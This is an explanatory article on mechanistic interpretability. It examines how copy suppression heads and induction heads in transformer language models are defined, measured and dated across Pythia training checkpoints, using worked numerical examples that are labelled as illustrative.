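# When copy suppression heads form during transformer training, and whether they recur across model sizes and families

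## Attention heads, copying and training checkpoints

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Most language models are transformers, whose components include attention heads, which read information from earlier positions in the text and write a vector at the current one. Many heads copy, making the model more likely to produce a name again once it has appeared. Suppression heads make a token less likely when they attend to it. The best-studied case is copy suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines it as making a token less likely when it appears earlier in the text and earlier layers already predict it.

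Researchers can't tell from a finished model which parts developed first, so they need copies saved partway through training, called checkpoints. They want to know whether copying heads form before or after the suppression heads that counteract them, and whether suppression recurs in all models or only in those of certain sizes, designs or training runs. Most of the evidence on timing comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) and *Copying Before Suppression* by Dahiya and Blondin (2026), which both follow heads through the training of Pythia, a family of openly released models.

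### How a head raises or lowers a logit

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what a head does. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which initially represents the token at that position. In every layer, the attention heads and the feed-forward block, a small network that works on one position at a time, compute outputs from the current stream and add them to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of all these outputs. Because components only add to the stream and never overwrite it, one can cancel an earlier output only by adding its negative.

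To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, a stored vector for that token. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The result is the token's logit. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely.

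Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the head's output with that token's unembedding vector. For example, a toy model's stream might have two numbers, with unembedding vectors (2, 1) for Mary and (1, 2) for John.

| Contribution | Vector | Mary's logit | John's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Copying head | (0, 1) | +1 | +2 |
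| Suppression head | (1, −2) | 0 | −3 |
| Final sum | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |

The earlier layers give the two names equal logits. The copying head raises John's logit by 2 and, because the two unembedding vectors overlap, Mary's by 1. If the model stopped there, it would rank John above Mary. The suppression head lowers John's logit by 3 and does not change Mary's. Counting only the two names, Mary's probability falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after the copying head, then rises to 88 percent after the suppression head.

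Real models complicate the arithmetic in two ways. A normalisation step rescales the final vector before the comparison, so the shares add up only relative to that scaling. A head's output also feeds into later layers, which may amplify or undo its effect, and the dot product measures only the head's direct contribution.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head's output depends on two choices that Elhage and colleagues showed to be separable. For the current position the head computes a query vector, and for each position up to and including the current one a key vector. The dot products of query and keys, after a softmax, become attention weights that sum to one. The parameters behind these weights form the QK circuit (query-key), which settles where the head attends. The OV circuit (output-value) settles what the head writes once it attends there. Writing A(i, j) for the weight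 that position i gives to position j, and x(j) for the residual stream at j, the output at position i is

h(i) = Σ over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j),

where W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The product W_O W_V is the same at every position, and only the weights and the stream vary.

Suppression shows up in the logits only once a head both attends to a token and has an OV circuit that lowers that token's logit. Suppose a head's OV circuit would lower John's logit by 6 if all its attention went to John. With 90 percent of its attention there, the head lowers the logit by 5.4. With 1 percent, it lowers the logit by 0.06, too little to reveal from the output alone what the OV circuit can do. A head might also attend to John early in training but write nothing of consequence.

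The OV circuit also gives a first way to tell the two kinds of head apart. In a one-layer model it expands into a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and each diagonal entry shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. Positive diagonal entries indicate copying, and negative ones indicate suppression. With around 50,000 tokens the table has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues, which measure how much the matrix stretches or flips particular directions. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. They did not consider this conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

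An induction head is a copying head that, in a text of the form A B ... A, attends to B and raises B's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it raises the logit of "sat". This requires two heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head writes which token came just before, so the position of "sat" carries the information "preceded by cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and its OV circuit copies it. A model with a single layer cannot do this, since the second head must read what the first one wrote.

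Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a behavioural definition. They gave models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict random tokens, so a head that merely copies plausible words should fail the test.

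### The Mary and John task

Both timing studies use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural continuation is Mary. In the usual notation, Mary is IO, the indirect object, and John is S, the subject. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of John, and END is the final position, here the word "to", from which the model must predict the name.

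The prompt contains two names that a head could copy, and the wrong one, John, appears twice. A model can get the answer right by raising Mary's logit, lowering John's, or both, so the task is well suited to studying suppression. It is less suited to studying induction in the strict sense. The last token, "to", appeared once before, followed by "the", so the A B ... A rule applied at END favours "the" over either name. Heads that raise John's logit at END are copying heads, but they need not be following the induction rule.

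Two measures summarise performance. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name,

LD = logit(IO) − logit(S),

with both logits taken at END. Forced-choice accuracy is the fraction of prompts on which LD is above zero, and guessing would give one half. The two can disagree. Four prompts with logit differences of +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −3 give an accuracy of 75 percent and an average of about −0.68. Accuracy counts wins, and the average also registers their size.

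GPT-2 Small does well on both measures. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 percent, however, because the rest of the vocabulary also competes, which neither measure captures. A rise in logit difference also does not by itself show whether Mary's logit rose or John's fell. Suppression raises the logit difference when a head lowers John's logit and reduces it when a head lowers Mary's.

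If Mary always came first, a model could infer the answer from position alone. Dahiya and Blondin therefore permute the order of the names in every sentence template and balance which of the two names repeats.

### Describing, replacing and swapping

The weakest evidence about a head's role is descriptive. A researcher runs the model without intervening on it and records how much attention the head gives to, say, S2, and the dot product of the head's output with John's unembedding vector. A head with high attention and a strongly negative dot product looks like a suppressor. Both measurements are exact, but neither is enough to determine what the model would do without the head, because later layers might compensate for its output or depend on it for something else.

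Attention patterns alone are even weaker evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which researchers dramatically altered attention patterns without changing a model's predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied models that worked on sequences of brackets. Heads with a nested attention pattern tended to appear in models that followed a nesting rule, but interventions showed that the pattern could suppress the rule and that blocking it could strengthen the rule-following behaviour. Similarly, attention patterns alone may not show whether a head suppresses the tokens it attends to.

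Replacing a head's output tests its causal effect. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant background. They instead used mean replacement, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. These prompts kept the sentence structure but contained three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that the head writes some name, but not which one. If LD falls after the replacement, the head's prompt-specific output was helping the correct name, and if LD rises, it was hurting it.

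The result can understate a head's importance. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the correct name only when the usual heads are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, is more selective. An activation is any intermediate vector that the model computes. In one of Dahiya and Blondin's experiments, the source prompt has Alice in place of the second John. They run the model on it and save the residual stream at S2 in a band of layers. Then they run the original prompt, overwrite the stream at S2 with the saved vectors, and measure LD at the end of the run. The prompt still contains John twice, but the internal state at S2 comes from a sentence without the repetition.

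Which components such a test detects depends on the pair of prompts. Changing the final clause to "Mary gave a drink to" keeps both names but reverses the answer, so patching between the two versions picks out components that respond to which name repeats and misses those that respond only to the presence of names. The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that putting activations from a normal prompt into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs them. If either of two heads is sufficient on its own, knocking out only one changes nothing.

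*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to distinguish these methods. Observation can show an association between an attention pattern and a behaviour, but a factor earlier in the model could produce both. Only an intervention, whether replacement or patching, supports the claim that changing the component changes the behaviour, because the experimenter changes the component while leaving the input alone. Even then, the claim covers only an average effect over the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may contribute to the behaviour, and the component may act differently in other text.

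### The Pythia checkpoints

All of these methods work on a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at any point in training, but most older models came with few checkpoints or none. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models designed to fill that gap. The suite has eight model sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.

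| Model (parameters) | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The number of heads does not grow steadily with model size, and the 1B model has fewer than the 160M model. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so L8H9 is the tenth head in the ninth layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a smaller 14M model, which was added to the suite later and also has the full set of checkpoints.

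Each model has 154 of them. The first is the untrained model at initialisation. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and from step 1,000 there is one every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000. A step is one update of the parameters, and at every size it uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Some studies count steps and others tokens, and the conversion is a multiplication:

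step 1,000: 1,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 2.1 billion tokens

step 3,000: 3,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 6.3 billion tokens

The full run comes to about 300 billion.

The checkpoint schedule is dense in the first 512 steps and coarse just afterwards. If a copying head and a suppression head both develop between steps 1,000 and 2,000, a span of 2.1 billion training tokens, the released checkpoints cannot show which came first. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also analysed a separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the period of interest. For the other sizes, they had only the 1,000-step spacing.

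## What counts as a suppression head

In the broad sense, a suppression head is any attention head that lowers the logit of a token it attends to. Copy suppression also requires that earlier layers already predict that token. Heads can lower a token's logit for different reasons, so two studies of when suppression heads form may be following different heads. McDougall and colleagues worked out the idea of copy suppression on a single head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, and Tigges and colleagues took their definition of copy suppression heads from that work.

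### How L10H7 works

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Earlier components of GPT-2 Small copy a word from earlier in the text, which raises the logit of "love". Head L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, then reads the residual stream. At the position of "and", its query matches the key at "love", so it attends there. Its OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector for "love", which lowers that token's logit.

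As a made-up example, suppose that without L10H7 the model would give "love" 60 percent, "war" 30 percent and all other tokens combined 10 percent. At full attention, the head's OV circuit would lower the logit for "love" by 2.5. The head puts 80 percent of its attention on "love", so it lowers the logit by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. That multiplies the weight of "love" by about 0.14. After rescaling, "love" has 17 percent, "war" 62 percent and the rest 21 percent. The head doesn't change the logit for "war", whose probability rises only because the logit for "love" fell.

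The same thing happens in ordinary web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", and the correct continuation is "passwords". To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues took the 5 percent of completions where removing the head did the most damage, which account for half of its total benefit, and sampled from them. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

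- a token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted;
- that token was one of the two that the head attended to most;
- it was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

By that count, 80 percent of the sample qualified. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The sample also comes from the cases where the head matters most, so the figure can't be generalized to everything L10H7 does.

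### The evidence in the parameters

A head's OV and QK circuits depend only on its parameters, so researchers can also test them without running the model on any text. To test the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated how every logit would change if L10H7 attended to a single token. They represented the token by what they call its effective embedding, which is the output of the model's first feed-forward block for that token alone. They chose this over the raw embedding because later layers of GPT-2 Small rely on it more.

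The attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most for 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5 percent for 98.9 percent. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". Ranking the logits is a stricter test than checking for a negative sign on the diagonal of the OV table, because a head that lowered every logit by the same amount would pass the sign test but leave all the probabilities unchanged. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78 percent of the time.

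The QK test measures what draws the head's attention. Each query was one token's unembedding vector, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token, and the keys were the effective embeddings of the whole vocabulary. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head could produce this result simply by matching similar vectors. But with effective embeddings as the queries too, the match was much weaker. L10H7 therefore responds more to the token the model is about to predict than to the token it has just read. L3H0, a duplicate-token head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern.

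The account is less complete for real residual streams, which contain far more than one token's vector. McDougall and colleagues recomputed L10H7's attention on real text using only the part of the query that lies along each token's unembedding vector. This preserved 25 percent of the head's effect. They raised the figure to 61 percent by including the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head attended mainly to a capitalised word. This suggested to them that the method was missing cases of copy suppression and that the head had no separate job. Still, something unidentified in the query also helps to trigger the head.

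### The CSPA score

Copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) measures how much of a head's effect copy suppression explains. It deletes everything the head does except copy suppression, then checks how far the model's predictions move. It does this by placing two restrictions on the attention-weighted sum that makes up the head's output.

1. It keeps the vectors from only the 5 percent of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the others with averages. The predictions come from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.
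2. From each vector it keeps, it retains only the component along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if that component is negative.

In the earlier example, CSPA would take the output vector that comes from "love" and keep only the part that lowers the logit for "love". This would discard the vector's effects on other words, except those that result from overlapping unembedding vectors.

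The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is the model's original distribution over next tokens and π′ the distribution after an ablation, the divergence is

D(π ‖ π′) = Σ over t of π(t) · log(π(t) / π′(t)),

which is zero only when the two are identical. Averaging over many positions in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, gives D_CSPA for the restricted head and D_MA for a baseline that replaces the head's whole direct effect with its mean. Then

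CSPA score = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA.

If removing the head moves the predictions by 0.10 on average and CSPA moves them by 0.02, the score is 80 percent. A score of 100 percent means that CSPA did not change the predictions, and zero means that it changed them as much as removing the head does. The score is negative if CSPA changes them more than that.

L10H7 scores 76.9 percent under CSPA. The attention restriction alone gives 95.2 percent and the output restriction alone 81.1 percent, so most of the shortfall comes from the output restriction. Part of that is probably because the head also suppresses words related to the attended one, which CSPA counts only to the extent that the two words' unembedding vectors overlap. In 42 percent of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but another token was suppressed more. In 90 percent of those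 cases, the other token was closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The 95.2 percent figure also needs some caution because the attention restriction uses a relative cut-off. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it always keeps about 50, even if the model predicts none of them with any confidence. The figure therefore shows that L10H7's effect comes mostly from tokens the model predicts more strongly than most others in the text, but not that the head acts only on confident predictions.

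The share of the head's effect that CSPA explains also depends on the metric. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. CSPA explains 82 percent of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45 percent when the effect is measured by the absolute size of the change at each position. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first figure but add up in the second. The divergence is also barely affected by changes to tokens that were already very unlikely, although these changes can matter for loss when one of those tokens is correct.

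A score of, say, 50 percent is not enough to identify a suppression head. When McDougall and colleagues applied the method to the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, L10H7 scored highest, but the two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect for many other heads. A middling score is hard to interpret without scores for comparable heads.

A head that does copy-suppress can also get a low score. Suppose a head copy-suppresses at 1 percent of positions, where removing it moves the predictions by 0.5, and does something unrelated at the other 99 percent, where removing it moves them by 0.02. Even if CSPA preserves the suppression perfectly and nothing else, the score is only about 20 percent. So a low score shows that copy suppression, as CSPA defines it, accounts for little of the head's average direct effect, but the head may still suppress at some positions or be important on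 a particular task.

### Why lowering the right answer can still pay

On the Mary and John task, L10H7 lowers the logit of Mary, the correct name. Training still favors this behavior because training minimizes average loss over all text, and copying is wrong often enough in ordinary text that suppressing it reduces that average.

In the "love and war" example, when "war" is correct, suppression raises its probability from 30 to 62 percent and cuts the loss from 1.20 to 0.47, a gain of 0.73. In a similar text where "love" is the next word, suppression lowers its probability from 60 to 17 percent and raises the loss by 1.27. Suppression therefore lowers the average loss only when copying is right less than about 37 percent of the time. Since the model gave the copied word a 60 percent probability before the head acted, a success rate that low would mean that the earlier layers had been badly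 overconfident.

This fits what McDougall and colleagues measured. Removing L10H7's direct effect on the output raised GPT-2 Small's loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.03, so on average the head helps. It also reduced the model's overconfidence, whereas most heads increased it. Yet the head did harm on almost as many completions as it improved. That isn't peculiar to suppression, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. (Whether reducing overconfidence is also the reason such heads form is a separate question.)

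The Mary and John prompts make L10H7 look harmful, because the earlier layers almost always promote the correct name, which the head then lowers. In Pythia, however, Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help on this task. Both names are strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the more repeated one, which is John. A head's effect on the logit difference is therefore a poor guide to whether it copy-suppresses, because the same mechanism lowers the correct name in one model family and the wrong name in another.

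### Anti-induction heads and negative name movers

Researchers had found suppression heads before McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression, and had named them after the tasks they were studying. Olsson and colleagues found heads, now called anti-induction heads, that attend to the token an induction head would attend to but lower its logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head attends to "sat" and makes it less likely as the next token.

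Wang and colleagues studied the Mary and John task and found heads that attend to "Mary" from the final position and lower its logit. They called these negative name movers, in contrast to name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers are L10H7 and L11H10.

McDougall and colleagues argue that both are copy suppression observed on a particular task. On the Mary and John task, the name movers raise Mary's logit, and L10H7 then lowers it. On a repeated sequence, induction heads raise the predicted token's logit first. A copy suppression head would then attend to that token and lower its logit, so it would look like an anti-induction head without having to match any patterns itself.

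If that is right, the same heads should suppress on both tasks. The researchers scored heads in GPT-2, Pythia and other small models by how much each directly lowered the correct token, first on the Mary and John task and then on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on each. Random sequences contain no names or grammar, so these heads' behavior can't depend on anything specific to the Mary and John task.

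The correlation is limited, though, because it leaves out heads that suppress on only one of the tasks, which are the ones that would count against the claim. A direct effect also doesn't show why a head attends where it does, so a head that did its own pattern matching could score just as well. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison with web text instead of the name task, they found that some heads suppressed only on the web text and others only on the random sequences. The unification is convincing for L10H7 and heads like it, but some anti-induction heads may work differently.

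Causal evidence shows that the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to Mary because the name movers have promoted her, as copy suppression requires. When the researchers replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers with one from prompts containing three different names, L10H7's attention to Mary exceeded its attention to the first John by only 0.08, and L11H10's gap almost vanished. But the promotion of Mary's logit is only part of the signal. When the researchers split the name movers' output into the part along Mary's unembedding vector and the remainder, the remainder contributed slightly more to the preference for Mary.

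### S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads, another group that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, lower John's logit only indirectly, by changing where later heads attend, so they don't count as suppression heads despite their name. They attend from the final position to the second John, and their output feeds into the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to John and more to Mary, so they copy John less.

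An S-inhibition head can do all of this without directly changing John's logit. Such a head is not a suppression head in the sense used here, even though replacing its output would greatly reduce the logit difference, as it would for a head that directly lowers John's logit.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later components make up for damage to earlier ones, complicates any experiment that removes heads. Copy suppression produces it automatically. If an experimenter disables the name movers, nothing promotes Mary as strongly, so the suppression heads have less to suppress. Suppose a suppression head normally lowers the logit difference by 2, but by only 0.5 once the name movers are disabled. The logit difference then falls by 1.5 less than the name movers' own contribution.

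McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of this compensation. If a component contributes x to the logit difference in the normal run and y after the ablation, its share is (y − x) divided by the sum of y − x over all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 percent. Backup heads, which copy Mary's name when the usual heads do not, contributed differently. They attend to a name less when the name movers promote it, whereas suppression heads attend to it more.

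Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 suppresses that token less in the next layer, and when L10H7 is removed, L11H10 suppresses it more. Replacing only one head's output can therefore underestimate that head's normal effect. Self-repair may also differ between training checkpoints. Removing a copying head can't trigger compensation by suppression heads before any have formed, but it can later, so the same experiment may give a smaller effect even if the copying head has not changed.

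### Hard cases for the definition

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) strictly requires earlier layers to have written a confident prediction of the attended token into the residual stream. A head that attends to every repeated word and lowers its logit, whether or not anything has promoted that word, would be a suppression head but would fail this condition. The Mary and John task can't distinguish such a head from one that meets the condition, because the model already gives both names a high probability. An experimenter would have to weaken the earlier prediction, as McDougall and colleagues did with the name movers, and see whether the head's attention falls.

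Another difficult case is a head whose OV circuit has negative eigenvalues but which rarely attends to repeated tokens. It has the capacity to suppress and seldom uses it. Eigenvalues are also an imperfect guide to that capacity. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table, in which each column gives the logit changes from attending to one token:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
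|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −3 | −4 |

Both eigenvalues are negative (−1 and −2), yet attending to token 1 raises that token's logit. It makes more sense to say that such a head could suppress some tokens than to call it a suppression head, at least until it attends to the tokens it can suppress.

Some heads suppress copying on only one task. If a head lowers the prediction of "John" on the Mary and John task because earlier layers have promoted that name, it is copy-suppressing there, even if it does something else in most other text. A study of that task alone can't distinguish such a head from a more general one like L10H7, and a CSPA score averaged over web text may not show the suppression at all.

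These cases matter because researchers have used several measures to find suppression heads. The table compares four of these measures on different heads. Output projection is the dot product of a head's output with a name's unembedding vector, and LD is the logit difference. The entries for L10H7 are measurements, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Head | OV sign | CSPA score | Output projection | Effect of replacing it |
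|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | Negative | 76.9% | Negative for Mary | LD should rise |
| Lowers John whether or not earlier layers predict him | Negative | Lower, as CSPA discards much of the effect | Negative for John | LD falls |
| Negative OV circuit, rarely attends to repeats | Negative | Little effect to measure | Near zero | Near zero |
| Copy-suppresses only on this task | Negative for names | Low | Negative for John | LD falls |
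| S-inhibition head | Either | Low, or little direct effect to measure | Can be zero | LD falls |

A search for the heads whose replacement lowers LD most would find S-inhibition heads and miss L10H7, the best-documented copy suppression head. It could also select a name mover, because replacing a head that promotes Mary also lowers LD. Dahiya and Blondin use this criterion to choose one head in each of three mature Pythia models, then describe what each head does by reporting its attention and output projection. All three heads attend to the second John and have a negative projection onto his name, so they are suppression heads in the broad sense.

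The measures still differ on how strongly each head suppresses. The chosen head at 1B parameters has a projection of −7.27, compared with −2.10 at 410M, yet replacing it lowers LD slightly less (1.59 compared with 1.76). Logits are not strictly comparable between models, but these results show that a large direct contribution need not mean a large causal effect. Mean replacement removes only what differs from the head's average output, and other heads may compensate.

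Changing the experiment also changes how many heads qualify. In a separate analysis of the released 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with a different first name. They kept the 14 heads that passed a validation test and worked by reducing support for the repeated name. Their main analysis of the same model follows one head, L8H9. Both selections are reasonable, but "the suppression heads of Pythia 160M" could mean the group of 14 or L8H9 alone, and the two may develop differently during training.

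It is less clear whether L8H9 is specifically a copy suppression head. Its replacement effect, attention and projection don't show whether it responds to an earlier prediction of John or to the repetition of his name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output on a prompt without the repetition, L8H9's attention to the second John fell from 0.93 to 0.68. But this swap removes early information about the repetition and may also weaken the prediction of John, so it can't separate the two explanations. Tigges and colleagues found that both names are already likely when Pythia's copy suppression heads act, so it is plausible that L8H9 responds to a prediction. A more direct test would be to disable the heads that promote John and check whether L8H9 still attends to his name.

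## When a head counts as formed, with induction heads as the reference case

Training changes a head's parameters a little at every step, so a head has no obvious moment of formation. A researcher might date it to the first checkpoint at which some score for the head moves away from zero, that score passes a threshold, removing the head reliably changes the model's output, or the model shows the behaviour the head supports. These dates can be thousands of steps apart, so a study that dates copying heads by one criterion and suppression heads by another could get their order wrong. Induction heads show how much the choice of criterion matters, because several groups have dated them by different criteria, in some of the same models.

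### Four dates for one head

In this made-up example, a researcher follows a suppression head through five checkpoints on the Mary and John task. The score is how much the head directly lowers John's logit. The causal effect is how much the logit difference falls when the researcher replaces the head's output with its mean, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Step | Score | Causal effect | Model's accuracy |
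|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.15 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 ± 0.15 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.10 ± 0.15 | 51% |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.70 ± 0.15 | 72% |

The score rises above zero at step 2,000 and passes a threshold of 0.5 at step 3,000. The causal effect is first distinguishable from zero at step 4,000, and accuracy first exceeds 60 percent at step 5,000.

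Most of these dates also depend on a choice of threshold or sample size. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the second date from step 3,000 to step 5,000. The causal date depends on the number of prompts, since four times as many would halve the interval. If the estimate at step 3,000 stayed at 0.10, the effect would then already count as reliable at that step. Accuracy depends on the rest of the model as well as on the head, and it can hide progress because it counts only correct predictions.

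The four dates need not come in this order either. With a high enough threshold, the causal effect can come first. The behaviour can also appear before the head forms, if other components produce it.

### Gaps between checkpoints and changes of head

A checkpoint study can only place a head's formation between two checkpoints, so the first checkpoint that meets the criterion marks the latest point at which the head could have formed. This matters most when a study uses only some of the available checkpoints, because the gaps are then wider than necessary.

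The choice of head can cause larger errors. Suppose two heads have these suppression scores, and a score of 0.5 counts as formed.

| Step | Head P | Head Q | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A researcher who picks the strongest head at the end of training and traces it backward will follow Q and conclude that suppression formed at step 3,000. But P was already suppressing at step 1,000 and had stopped by the end of training. A researcher who instead takes the best head at each checkpoint gets the last column, which looks like a single head that formed early, weakened and recovered, although neither P nor Q did this. The last column correctly shows that the model always had some suppressing head, so researchers can use it to date the function but not a particular head. It is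 also biased upward, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be above zero even if no head suppresses anything. This bias is larger in a model with 1,024 heads than in one with 48.

Scoring every head at every checkpoint avoids both problems. Xu (2026) did this for induction heads in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, using three openly released models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each has about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu gave the models random sequences containing A B ... A and measured each head's attention from the second A to B, relative to other positions. A head passed the screen if this ratio was at least 50.

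The set of heads that passed changed during training. In each model, only about a third of the heads that passed at either the first checkpoint with any passing heads or the last checkpoint passed at both. In OLMo 1B this was because more heads passed later, but in the other two models some strong heads also stopped passing. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, so a search limited to its final induction heads would miss them.

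Some of these heads had stopped contributing to induction, but others still did. Three of Pythia's early heads became attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points at step 3,000 but did not measurably reduce it at the end of training. One OLMoE head switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction can use, and removing it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. Accuracy on these sequences was only about 4 to 5 percent by then, so Xu compared each effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. Each model had only one training run, so different heads may well drop out in another run.

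The same could happen with suppression heads. Dahiya and Blondin chose L8H9 in the mature 160M model, so its trajectory alone can't rule out an earlier head that suppressed John and later stopped.

### The phase change

The idea that induction heads form at a definite time comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. This score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. They called this a phase change and found it at every model size they studied, except in one-layer models.

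To test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, and the improvement shifted with them. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, however, they describe their evidence as correlational, so other changes during the same period of training could explain part of the improvement.

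Their window gives the timing of a behaviour of the whole model, and the heads form at about the same time. It doesn't transfer directly to Pythia, because the number of parameter updates in a billion tokens can vary widely with the training setup. Two years later, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) still described the dynamics of induction head formation as relatively little known.

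### Induction and function-vector heads in Pythia

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives the most direct dates for induction head formation across Pythia sizes. It examines eight checkpoints in each of seven models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. Its induction score uses the same kind of repeated random sequence as the test by Olsson and colleagues, but measures only attention. The score is averaged over the top 2 percent of heads, which is about one head in the 70M model and 20 in the 6.9B model. In all seven models, it rose sharply at around step 1,000 and then levelled off or declined slightly.

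Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of a task that the prompt demonstrates by example. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word for the model to complete. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced the head's output with the saved average, and measured how much more strongly the model predicted the correct answer. This score began to rise only at around step 16,000 and rose gradually until the end of training.

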